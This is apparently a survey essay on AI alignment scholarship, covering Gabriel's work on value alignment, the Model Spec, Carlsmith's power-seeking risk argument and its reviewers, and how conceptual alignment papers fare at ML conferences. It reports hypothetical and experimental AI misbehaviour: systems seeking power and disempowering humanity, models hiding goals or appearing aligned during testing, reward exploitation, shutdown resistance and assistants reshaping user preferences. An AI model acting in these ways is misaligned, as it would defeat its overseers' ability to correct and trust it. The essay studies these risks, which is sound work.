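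**Choice behind a veil of ignorance.** In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society, so nobody can favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want some human control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. But they need to know what kind of system they are choosing principles for. They would presumably want different rules for a personal assistant, a company's product and a system that allocates welfare payments, and in 2020 nobody knew which of these advanced AI would turn out to be. Real people also never made this agreement and may not feel bound by it.

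**Social choice.** Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's views into one decision. Its main difficulty goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equally large groups vote on what an assistant should do when someone in debt asks it to place a bet:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who value freedom most | Place the bet | Warn first | Refuse |
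| People who value protection but accept a compromise | Warn first | Refuse | Place the bet |
| People who want protection, but hate nagging even more than betting | Refuse | Place the bet | Warn first |

Two of the three groups prefer placing the bet to warning, two prefer warning to refusing, and two prefer refusing to placing the bet. So whichever rule the designers pick, a majority prefers another. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that every method of combining individual rankings into a collective one violates at least one mild-looking condition.

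Gabriel is more hopeful about a democratic version, in which people discuss and vote on an AI's most general rules instead of having a machine continuously add up their preferences. Voting can make the rules legitimate because people have actually endorsed them. But somebody first has to decide who votes, including whether the voters are countries or individuals.

### Later work on preferences and claims

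Philosophers have since developed both parts of the paper. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which cites Gabriel, criticise a group of assumptions that they call "preferentist":

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as much as possible.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do so too.
3. Aligning an AI with one person means having it satisfy that person's preferences as much as possible.
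4. Aligning it with many people means doing the same for their combined preferences.

They think most approaches to alignment accept at least two of these. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements about which of its answers is better, and assumes that a reward function can represent their preferences.

One of their objections to the first assumption strengthens Gabriel's point about behaviour. The off-switch paper's formula for human error uses β to measure how unreliable a person is. If betting is worth 1 more to Maya than not betting, and β is 0.5, she bets 88% of the time. She also bets 88% of the time if betting is worth 1 *less* to her and β is −0.5, which describes someone who tends to choose what she likes least. Her choices don't rule out the second description, though it sounds absurd, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof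 by Armstrong and Mindermann that a general preference for simpler explanations doesn't either. So a machine needs some assumption about how people make mistakes before it can learn what they want.

They also argue that people often construct preferences from reasons and values that they cannot put on a single scale. Maya may have no settled view of how an evening at the races compares with her brother's trust, but a reward function has to score both on one scale anyway.

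*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if interacting with an AI changes what people want, a system could score well on satisfying preferences by changing them. For example, if an assistant slowly made Maya a keener gambler, her preferences would become easier to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people concerned. A bookmaker's chatbot, a debt adviser and a general assistant could then respond differently to Maya's request and all be well aligned. I find this more practical than a single set of principles for all AI, and Gabriel had already expected different kinds of AI to need different principles. But people disagree about what a good assistant would do, so the proposal reduces Gabriel's problem without solving it.

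Gabriel returns to fairness in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), written with Geoffrey Keeling. They reject two popular answers to what AI should be aligned with: human intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They consider both incomplete because they give too little guidance when a system affects several people in different settings. Maya's intentions, for instance, don't determine what her brother is owed. Gabriel and Keeling also think the usual justification for these answers is the wrong kind, because a system's principles need a public justification. On their account, the right principles are whichever ones fair processes produce.

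This makes a lot depend on what counts as a fair process. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that explicitly builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, uses the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. It recommends some randomness. If two people had claims of strength 3 and 1 to something indivisible, a lottery could give them chances of 75% and 25%, whereas always favouring the stronger claim would give the weaker one no weight. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest impartial deliberation as a way to identify principles.

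### Comparison with OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care. OpenAI announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

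Most of Gabriel's targets have a counterpart in the document. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) explains that faithfulness does not mean literal obedience. A model comparing job offers may use what it knows about the user, such as that they like predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. Past behaviour and remarks are therefore evidence of what someone wants, much as they are for Russell.

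OpenAI's Model Spec gives informed preferences a limited role. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision. The user's interests do not override their intentions either. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes a model that has $4,000 to book a business trip and must not exceed that limit, even if spending more would serve the user.

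Moral limits do override intentions. In another of Clubic's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model is not allowed to invent a death in the family. Gabriel recommends a similar structure, in which people direct an AI within a moral framework.

Under these rules, an assistant would probably leave Maya's rent alone, mention her debts, and bet the £200 if she confirmed. The case is harder if she had earlier told it to stop her from betting on impulse. In OpenAI's own example, a user who has asked for help resisting impulsive sweets orders a chocolate lava cake, and the model checks with the user and places the order if they confirm the exception. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to make their earlier instructions harder to override than this. Gabriel's distinctions don't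 settle whether Maya's earlier or later request should count, because both express her intentions.

The Spec differs most from Gabriel's proposal in who chooses the principles. OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company favours AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and it invites comments, but commenters have no vote. The 2025 version also called human safety and human rights "paramount", in a set of principles that Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. This resembles the human-rights route, but a company can commit itself to human rights without agreement among the people its models affect. Gabriel raised a similar worry about ethics codes written by companies.

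These similarities are not evidence that Gabriel influenced OpenAI. By Gabriel's account, technical researchers had already rejected literal obedience by 2020, and many were trying to align AI with intentions. CNA compares the new Spec to the written constitution that Anthropic, a rival company, uses to guide its models. The influence of Gabriel's paper is much easier to establish among writers on AI ethics, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite it and *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from it.

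## Carlsmith's power-seeking argument and what philosophical review adds

Gabriel asks what an AI should be aligned with, whereas Joseph Carlsmith asks how likely people are to get alignment so wrong that they permanently lose control of the future. Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk. He meant it partly to answer objections to earlier work, so it relies less on some of Bostrom's controversial assumptions. His argument doesn't require a single system to dominate the world, AI to improve itself extremely quickly, or anything to maximise a utility function. He still worries that a capable system with the wrong objectives would work against the people trying to correct it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

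### Six premises and their product

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The labels in the table are Thorstad's, and the last column shows what the final probability would be if that premise were certain and the other numbers stayed the same.

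| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
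| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Halving any one of the numbers halves the result. Someone who puts alignment difficulty at 80% instead of 40% gets 10.3%, and someone who puts it at 10% gets 1.3%.

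Carlsmith settles on 40% for alignment difficulty after weighing reasons on both sides. Developers choose systems by how well they perform and do not directly control their objectives, and a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is. But ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and companies have good reasons not to release systems they can't trust. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Governments might respond to damage on that scale with new laws, international agreements or bans. But he also thinks a world where things had already gone that badly would be in serious trouble.

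AI has advanced so much since 2021 that Carlsmith's 65% for whether APS systems will be possible now looks low. Raising it to 100% would increase his overall estimate only to 7.9% if nothing else changed. But his estimate of alignment difficulty would probably change too, because it partly reflects his view that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrive much sooner, researchers will have less time to learn how to align them.

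Carlsmith did not want readers to take the numbers very seriously. Low estimates for every premise gave him about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it was now above 10%, but he did not break the new figure down by premise. Modest changes to his estimates for the premises could explain the increase. For example, probabilities of 75%, 90%, 50%, 70%, 50% and 95% multiply to 11%.

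### Do six steps make the answer too low?

Suppose someone is reluctant to assign any claim about the future a probability above 80%. The highest probability they can reach for the conclusion is 51% with three premises and 26% with six, even if both lists describe exactly the same events.

People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of a later one. For example, an estimate for disempowerment should assume that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who forgets this might say 20% instead of 40%, which halves the final probability. A catastrophe could also happen in a way the premises leave out, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith lists all these problems himself and says he would add a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios.

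Several people who reviewed the report thought this was not nearly enough. Daniel Kokotajlo's numbers for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Nate Soares of MIRI, who put it above 77%, thought that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Eli Lifland argued similarly in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that this requires three things, and our cautious person gives each of them 80%. The chance of reaching safety is then 51% and the chance of failing is 49%, so the same caution that led to a low estimate of the risk now leads to a high one.

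A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the complaint more simply, arguing that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster, which seems like a lot.

Carlsmith replied in the *Draft report* discussion that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires. He also added an appendix with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and later thought 4% was closer. But Shah used the same premises, so any bias in the list would have affected him too. A better test would give the short list to some people and the long list to others.

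### Do the premises have enough support?

Thorstad reviewed the report as well, and thought 5% was far too high. His own estimate was 0.00002%, with 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Changing only those two numbers in Carlsmith's calculation lowers the result from 5% to 0.00016%. So most of their disagreement is about whether it will be hard to avoid building power-seeking systems and whether such systems would disempower humanity.

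Thorstad's 2026 paper also criticises the usual informal argument for the strong form of instrumental convergence that Carlsmith needs. The argument is that people will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks "misaligned" is too broad, because it includes systems nobody needs to fear, such as one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

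A system is dangerous only if it cares far too little about people losing power, or cares about something else enough to outweigh that concern. Suppose a system values each paperclip at 1 and counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000,000. It thinks disempowerment is very bad, but would still take over if that let it make two million extra paperclips. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and says that nobody has given good reasons to expect misalignment this severe.

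There are real examples of milder misalignment. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that more capable systems with broader training should make fewer such mistakes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers such examples, conceptual arguments and expert opinion, and found the evidence concerning but inconclusive about extreme forms of power-seeking.

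Carlsmith has a partial answer to the green tea example. He defines alignment difficulty in terms of systems that would seek power in unintended ways, so a harmless tea enthusiast does not count. He therefore isn't relying on a loose use of "misaligned", but the definition doesn't explain why the probability should be 40%. Ben Garfinkel's review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, restates the main reason for concern, which is close to Bostrom's point that a system with bad goals might behave well during testing. Garfinkel still gave alignment difficulty a probability of only 15%, because he thought developers might easily select for systems that do not seek power.

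Thorstad's 0.1% estimate also needs support. If nobody has shown that misalignment will be severe, we have good reason to doubt Carlsmith's estimate, but not to be 99.9% confident that developers can easily avoid the problem.

### From published reviews to an Oxford chapter

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the 2021 report and published twelve, ten of them under the reviewers' names. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers and a software engineer. Most gave a probability for each premise as well as an overall estimate. Seven of the twelve overall estimates were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it. Carlsmith responded to some of the reviewers' comments.

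The separate numbers are more useful than the totals because they show disagreements that can't be seen from the totals. The philosophers David Wallace and Christian Tarsney reached similar totals, about 2% and 3.5%. Wallace put the probability that APS systems would be possible by 2070 at only 10%, but the probability of power-seeking at 95%. Tarsney's figures were 55% and 40%. If APS systems turn out to be possible, Wallace's other numbers imply a risk of about 17%, whereas Tarsney's imply about 6%.

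The later version appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. When Carlsmith announced this version in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), he said it was less than half as long as the report. It keeps the same six premises, and the main change to the conclusion is the probability estimate, which is above 10% according to Riley Harris's *Summary* of the shorter version.

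A referee could check whether Carlsmith defined his terms clearly, used them consistently and answered the main objections. Checking that the conclusion follows is easy, because anyone who accepts the six conditional probabilities has to accept their product.

Referees could not check the probabilities in the same way, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to compare them with. In the 2021 report, the 65% for possibility comes mainly from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not discuss. He says he hadn't thought very much about the 95% for catastrophe. A referee can ask for better reasons or a wider range, but another referee with different views about AI might ask for the opposite change.

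Academic publishers do not usually publish referees' reports, so readers of the chapter learn less about the disagreements than readers of the earlier reviews. A university press has the advantage of being independent of the author's employer, which chose the report's reviewers.

Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, co-edited the book. He may not have endorsed the chapter or been the editor who handled it, but his role makes it hard to claim that only believers decided what went into the volume. Its contributors also include both supporters and critics of longtermism.

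### Philosophers take up the subject

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a fellowship for philosophers who wanted to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on making AI systems robust to attack, and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS. According to the Center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows wrote eighteen papers and received $50,000 for a workshop to bring philosophers and technical researchers together. They also set up a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, edited the issue.

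The programme's output includes early drafts of Gallow's paper on random desires and Thornley's on the shutdown problem. The literature on instrumental convergence would be noticeably smaller without the programme.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, introduced other philosophers to the debate. It reviews two arguments for catastrophic risk. One is about power-seeking, and the other is the singularity hypothesis, which holds that once AI reaches the human level, it will rapidly improve until it far exceeds us.

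Thorstad criticised the singularity hypothesis in *Philosophical Studies*. He argued, among other things, that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so improvements to AI might slow down instead of speeding up. In Bostrom's equation, this means the difficulty of improvement rises. This is a more serious problem for Bostrom than for Carlsmith, whose argument could succeed even if AI took decades to reach the necessary capabilities.

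Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in the journal *AI & Society* that language agents, a new kind of AI system, had made catastrophe less likely. A language agent uses a language model to reason, and keeps its goals, plans and memories as ordinary text. People can give it a goal in English instead of designing a reward, and they can read its plans. If the text accurately describes what the agent is doing and why, this reduces two of the problems that make alignment difficult, because goals are easier to specify and bad intentions are easier to spot. The argument is weaker if the text is inaccurate, or if developers train the agent further with a flawed reward.

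Inchul Yum replied to this paper in a 2024 article, listed on PhilArchive, which argues that if language agents are easy to align, terrorists and rogue states can align them with destructive goals. Kirk-Giannini answered in the same journal that year. Carlsmith's calculation leaves out the danger Yum describes, because it covers only systems that seek power against their developers' intentions.

Also in *Philosophical Studies*, Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety work could make things worse. They assume that AI will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful first. Suppose an AI would do 3 units of harm if it failed now, and 10 if safety measures delayed the failure. If failure is certain, the safety measures add 7 units of harm. But if they also reduce the chance of failure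 to 20%, the expected harm is 2, less than the 3 from doing nothing. The conclusion depends on failure being almost inevitable, which few people working on safety would accept.

Cappelen and Hawthorne later joined Goldstein to write the opening article of a new journal, *Philosophy of AI*. According to Löhr, one of its two editors-in-chief, they divide the argument for human extinction into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop progress, or people could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that lead them to spare us, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones.

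Extinction requires all four of these to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 66%. The calculation works like Carlsmith's, but the list draws attention to what people could do. A government that thinks a ban is the best hope should act differently from one that expects to be able to detect dangerous systems.

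The journal published four commentaries on the article and a response from its authors. This is closer to the open reviews of Carlsmith's report than to ordinary refereeing, because readers can see both the objections and the answers.

### Independent critics or a small circle?

On an optimistic view, philosophical review brought in critics who found the weakest steps and made defenders state their claims more precisely. A more sceptical view is that much of this literature exists because a few funders paid for it, and that its authors share assumptions that outsiders would reject.

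The sceptic can point to a lot of overlap among the funders, authors, editors and organisers. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith when he wrote the report, commissioned the reviews and funded the fellowship. It also gave grants to Harris, who discloses this in the *Summary*. Kirk-Giannini co-wrote both the *Philosophy Compass* survey and the paper on language agents, and co-edited the special issue. Müller organised the conference that led to Bostrom's 2012 paper, spoke to the fellows in 2023 and founded *Philosophy of AI* with Löhr. That journal's advisory board includes Cappelen, whose article opened its first volume. However, the journal uses double-blind review and receives money from German research funders. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it.

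As with the early texts on alignment, the number of papers therefore probably overstates the number of independent judgements behind them.

However, the fellows' work suggests that the money did not buy their agreement with arguments like Carlsmith's. Gallow argued that most of Bostrom's convergent goals do not follow from the assumptions he considered, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents reduce the danger. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and criticise the field for making catastrophic risk its central concern. They think AI safety should include all work on preventing harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini both appear in the fellowship's list of publications. Open Philanthropy also published Thorstad's review, which put the risk about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith, its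 own employee, had.

The funding therefore probably affected which questions philosophers asked much more than which answers they gave. The critics' objections are worth taking seriously whoever funded them, because readers can check the reasoning. But counting papers is a poor way to estimate how many philosophers accept Carlsmith's argument, because a philosopher who thinks the whole subject is too speculative is unlikely to apply for a fellowship on it or spend a year writing an article about it.

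## Why papers without experiments fit poorly at machine learning conferences

Carlsmith's report and the replies to it reached readers through a grantmaker's website, philosophy journals and a university press. If Carlsmith had sent the report to NeurIPS, reviewers would have scored it by criteria designed mainly for papers that present results. A conceptual paper is likely to score badly on those criteria even if its reasoning is good.

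### What reviewers have to judge

In 2016 NeurIPS asked reviewers to score papers on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. By 2022 reviewers were scoring soundness, presentation and contribution. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS tells main-track reviewers to consider quality, clarity, significance and originality, in much the same words as in 2022. The table compares a typical experimental paper with Bostrom's 2012 paper on some of the questions for reviewers.

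| What reviewers consider | Typical experimental paper | Bostrom's 2012 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Are the claims well supported, for example by theory or experiments? | It reports measurements | It offers reasoning and thought experiments |
| Does it handle a difficult task better than earlier work? | It beats a baseline, meaning an existing method | It has no task on which to compare methods |
| Could an expert reproduce the results? | Yes, with the code and settings | An expert can check the reasoning, but there is no result to reproduce |
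| Are other people likely to build on it? | They might use the method | They might, as Turner and colleagues later did |
| Does it offer new insights or ways to frame a problem? | Sometimes | Yes |

Nothing here forbids a conceptual paper, and Bostrom's would do well on the last two questions. But a reviewer who wants to reject such a paper can easily cite the first three, while one who likes it has to predict that people will find it useful.

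Reviewers' training makes the fit worse. NeurIPS recruits most of its reviewers from people who publish machine learning research. They can spot an unfairly weak baseline, but few have studied metaethics. A reviewer who has never read Hume might be too generous because they don't notice that Bostrom's argument depends on whether a belief can motivate an agent without a desire. They might also notice this but be too harsh because they don't know that Bostrom's fallback arguments are meant to address it.

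The nine-page limit also hurts conceptual papers more than experimental ones. In an experimental paper, extra results can go in an appendix while the main result stays where reviewers will see it. In a conceptual paper, much of the support for the claim comes from answering objections. If those answers go in an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read, the argument looks weaker than it is.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) studies what the field rewards. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and noted which qualities the authors presented as strengths. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

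These figures describe what successful authors wrote, not how reviewers scored their papers. But authors learn what to emphasise partly from reviews, and a paper like Bostrom's has no performance results to report and is almost entirely about potential harm.

Reviewing is also very noisy. In 2021 NeurIPS gave about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of those papers. If each committee accepted 23 papers out of 100 and they disagreed on 23, each would accept 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, or about half of its acceptances. So a single decision on a conceptual paper is poor evidence of whether reviewers are prejudiced against such papers. The experiment did not compare conceptual papers with other kinds, and I know of no study that has measured how much worse conceptual papers do.

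### Steinhardt's two approaches

*More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of blog posts by Berkeley machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, contrasts two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy.

Researchers who take the engineering approach start with existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach think about very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, that would make no sense for current ones. Steinhardt says that strong supporters of the engineering approach tend to see the other side as confused and ungrounded, while strong supporters of the philosophy approach think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety.

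Engineers and philosophers can agree on a conclusion and still not accept each other's papers. Both think that machines with the wrong objectives are a problem, but an engineer might believe this because recommendation systems promote harmful posts to keep people clicking, and a philosopher because of the arguments in *Superintelligence*. A conference reviewer who takes the engineering approach would therefore reject a philosopher's paper for its evidence even while agreeing with its main claim.

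Steinhardt came to think that most machine learning researchers underrate the philosophy approach. His reason is that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For example, a small lump of uranium won't start a nuclear reaction, but enough of it packed together will. Machine learning systems have similarly gained new abilities as they grew. If this continues, someone who studies only current systems will miss some of the problems of future ones.

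This supports using thought experiments to decide what to look for, but not trusting them to predict what will happen. Someone who had never seen a nuclear reaction could have imagined many strange things that a large lump of uranium might do, and nearly all of them would have been wrong. Steinhardt also defends the engineers, because he thinks experimental findings often hold for much larger systems than the ones tested.

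### Can anyone test a claim about future systems?

A common objection to conceptual work on alignment is that arguments about superintelligence concern systems nobody has built, so no experiment can show that the arguments are wrong. Machine learning researchers settle disagreements with experiments, so they have little use for such arguments. This objection would remain even if reviewers were better trained and papers were longer.

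The lack of experiments is a bad objection to the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what kinds of mind are possible. Critics can refute such a claim by finding a contradiction or a counterexample, and counterexamples led Armstrong to narrow the thesis. Thorstad's Dreamland example, which involved no experiment, also seriously weakened an argument from the power-seeking theorems.

The objection is stronger against instrumental convergence, which is supposed to help predict behaviour. Defenders can reply that the thesis has implications for current models. If agents with many different goals have a reason to keep running, some of these models might avoid shutdown even though nobody trained them to. Researchers have tested this, with the mixed results described earlier.

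However, such tests can't settle much. Suppose you think it is 50% likely that highly capable systems will resist shutdown. You also think that today's models would resist in a particular test with probability 0.6 if this is true and 0.4 if it is false. If they resist, your probability should rise to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

and if they don't, it should fall to 0.4. The claim is testable, but believers and sceptics could both reasonably keep most of their original opinion. The test would be worth more if today's models were more like the systems that people are worried about, so this reply has become stronger as AI has improved.

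The objection is strongest against numerical estimates of the risk. Carlsmith first estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. If none has happened by then, that will have been the likely outcome under both his estimate and one of 0.00002%.

Defenders also point out that theory papers have no experiments. NeurIPS tells reviewers that "a theory paper shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments", but also that the main criterion for such papers is whether the mathematics is correct. Reviewers can check a proof, but they can't check Carlsmith's probabilities. The comparison shows that a conference can do without experiments if it has another way to check a paper, but not that philosophical argument provides such a check.

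Writers of position papers rarely say what would change their minds, whatever their subject. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) used an AI model to classify 191 papers and found that only one explicitly stated what observation would refute its position. The model was able to produce such an observation for all 191. Writers of conceptual alignment papers could add a sentence naming one, which would answer part of the objection that their claims are untestable.

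### Proofs, toy environments and workshops

People who wanted to present these arguments at machine learning conferences usually turned them into something reviewers knew how to assess. Turner and colleagues proved theorems about power-seeking, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formulated the assistance game.

A toy environment, a very simple simulated world, can serve the same purpose for a claim about behaviour. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in a long conceptual report that training could give a system a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, and that the difference might not show until circumstances changed. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2022). They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the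 agent often ran past it to the end.

The experiment made the argument much easier to publish, but it narrowed the claim to one that an agent can skilfully pursue the wrong thing. The report's more worrying suggestion, that a system might understand its training and hide its real goal until later, does not apply to an agent that only knows how to run and jump.

Authors can also submit to workshops, which are small meetings attached to a conference, usually with lighter reviewing. Workshop papers are not normally part of the main proceedings. NeurIPS's guidelines contrast main-track papers with workshop submissions, whose ideas may be only partly supported. An author can get useful comments and meet interested researchers at a workshop, but acceptance there does much less for an argument's reputation than acceptance at the main conference.

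NeurIPS now has a main-track category, "Concept & Feasibility", that sounds more promising. It is for ideas that are too large to validate in one paper, and authors may support them with a combination of empirical, analytical and conceptual arguments. But the ideas must be very original, and reviewers also have to consider whether the paper's evaluations indicate its wider importance. NeurIPS (2026) gives as examples two older papers that both contain experiments, one on a new kind of neural network and one on a faster statistical method. Bostrom's paper seems unlikely to be accepted in this category.

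The other categories are slightly more open to conceptual work than their names suggest. NeurIPS tells reviewers of theory papers to value new definitions that give people a vocabulary for studying a problem. Its examples of suitable work include a proof, under "Negative Results", that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and a paper, under evaluations and datasets, whose main contribution is a definition of fairness. Philosophers regularly do this sort of work, but these papers state their definitions mathematically, so a philosopher with a similar idea would probably need to do the same or find a co-author who can.

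### A reframed argument at ICLR 2024

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, makes the case for catastrophic risk from AI in terms that machine learning researchers use. It went online in 2022 and appeared at ICLR in 2024. ICLR had no position-paper track, so the paper went through the same review process as papers with new methods and benchmarks.

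Bostrom starts with an ideal agent that could have almost any goal. Ngo and colleagues start with how companies train large models, which is to have them learn from a huge amount of data and then reward them for answers that people like. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People make mistakes when they judge a model's behaviour, so training sometimes rewards behaviour that only looks good.
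2. A model that understands its own situation could learn to exploit these mistakes when people are unlikely to notice.
3. Training could also give a model goals that it carries over into new situations, and these may not be the goals its developers wanted.
4. A capable model with such goals would have reasons to seek power, and to appear aligned while it did so.

The conclusion is close to Bostrom's and Carlsmith's, but reviewers could check much of the argument against published research. For example, they could look up whether models exploit flawed rewards and decide whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. It would have been much harder to check Bostrom's claim that a mind could be superb at planning but lack the faculty for understanding moral facts.

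The fourth step still requires a leap from current models to much more capable ones. Presenting an argument in the language of deep learning makes it easier for specialists to find mistakes, but doesn't make the argument more likely to be true. The paper's acceptance shows that the main track was not completely closed to conceptual work on alignment. One paper doesn't support much more than that, given how often two NeurIPS committees disagreed.

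### Position-paper tracks

ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024. Its organizers said in the call for papers that many important contributions did not fit the usual form of a conference paper, and they listed the concerns of "the AI/AGI safety community" among the suitable topics. Reviewers had to judge whether a paper presented a compelling perspective, even if they disagreed with it. They volunteered for the track, so authors were probably less likely to get reviewers who think essays have no place at a conference.

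Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in one of that year's papers that people who train AI on conflicting human judgements should use social choice theory. Four years earlier, Gabriel had suggested in a philosophy journal that social choice could be a way to arrive at fair principles.

NeurIPS followed ICML in 2025 with its own position paper track and adopted most of ICML's criteria, including that a paper should be likely to start a constructive discussion. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, the track's chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), reported that they rejected 140 of 657 submissions (21%) without review. They rejected papers whose arguments they had trouble understanding and many that argued everyone should use the authors' new method.

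NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 papers that remained after withdrawals, or about 8%, a lower rate than in the conference's other tracks. The organisers said that they wanted to give each accepted paper more attention, and that some excellent papers were a poor fit because they needed specialist knowledge that might limit discussion. This standard is awkward for philosophy, where a good argument often requires specialist knowledge.

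The reviewing was also unreliable. About 35% of the reviewers did not respond, according to NeurIPS (2026), and the organisers had to find emergency replacements. Authors could not discuss their papers with reviewers and answered a survey instead. This was a disadvantage for papers that consist entirely of argument, because a misreading is especially harmful to them.

NeurIPS changed several of these rules for 2026. It restored discussion between authors and reviewers, aimed for acceptance standards closer to those of its other tracks, and put more weight on how well a paper argues its position. Its call for position papers accepts "arguments from reasoning" as support and allows methods from any discipline "without restriction". As written, this is the most welcoming description of conceptual work that either conference has published.

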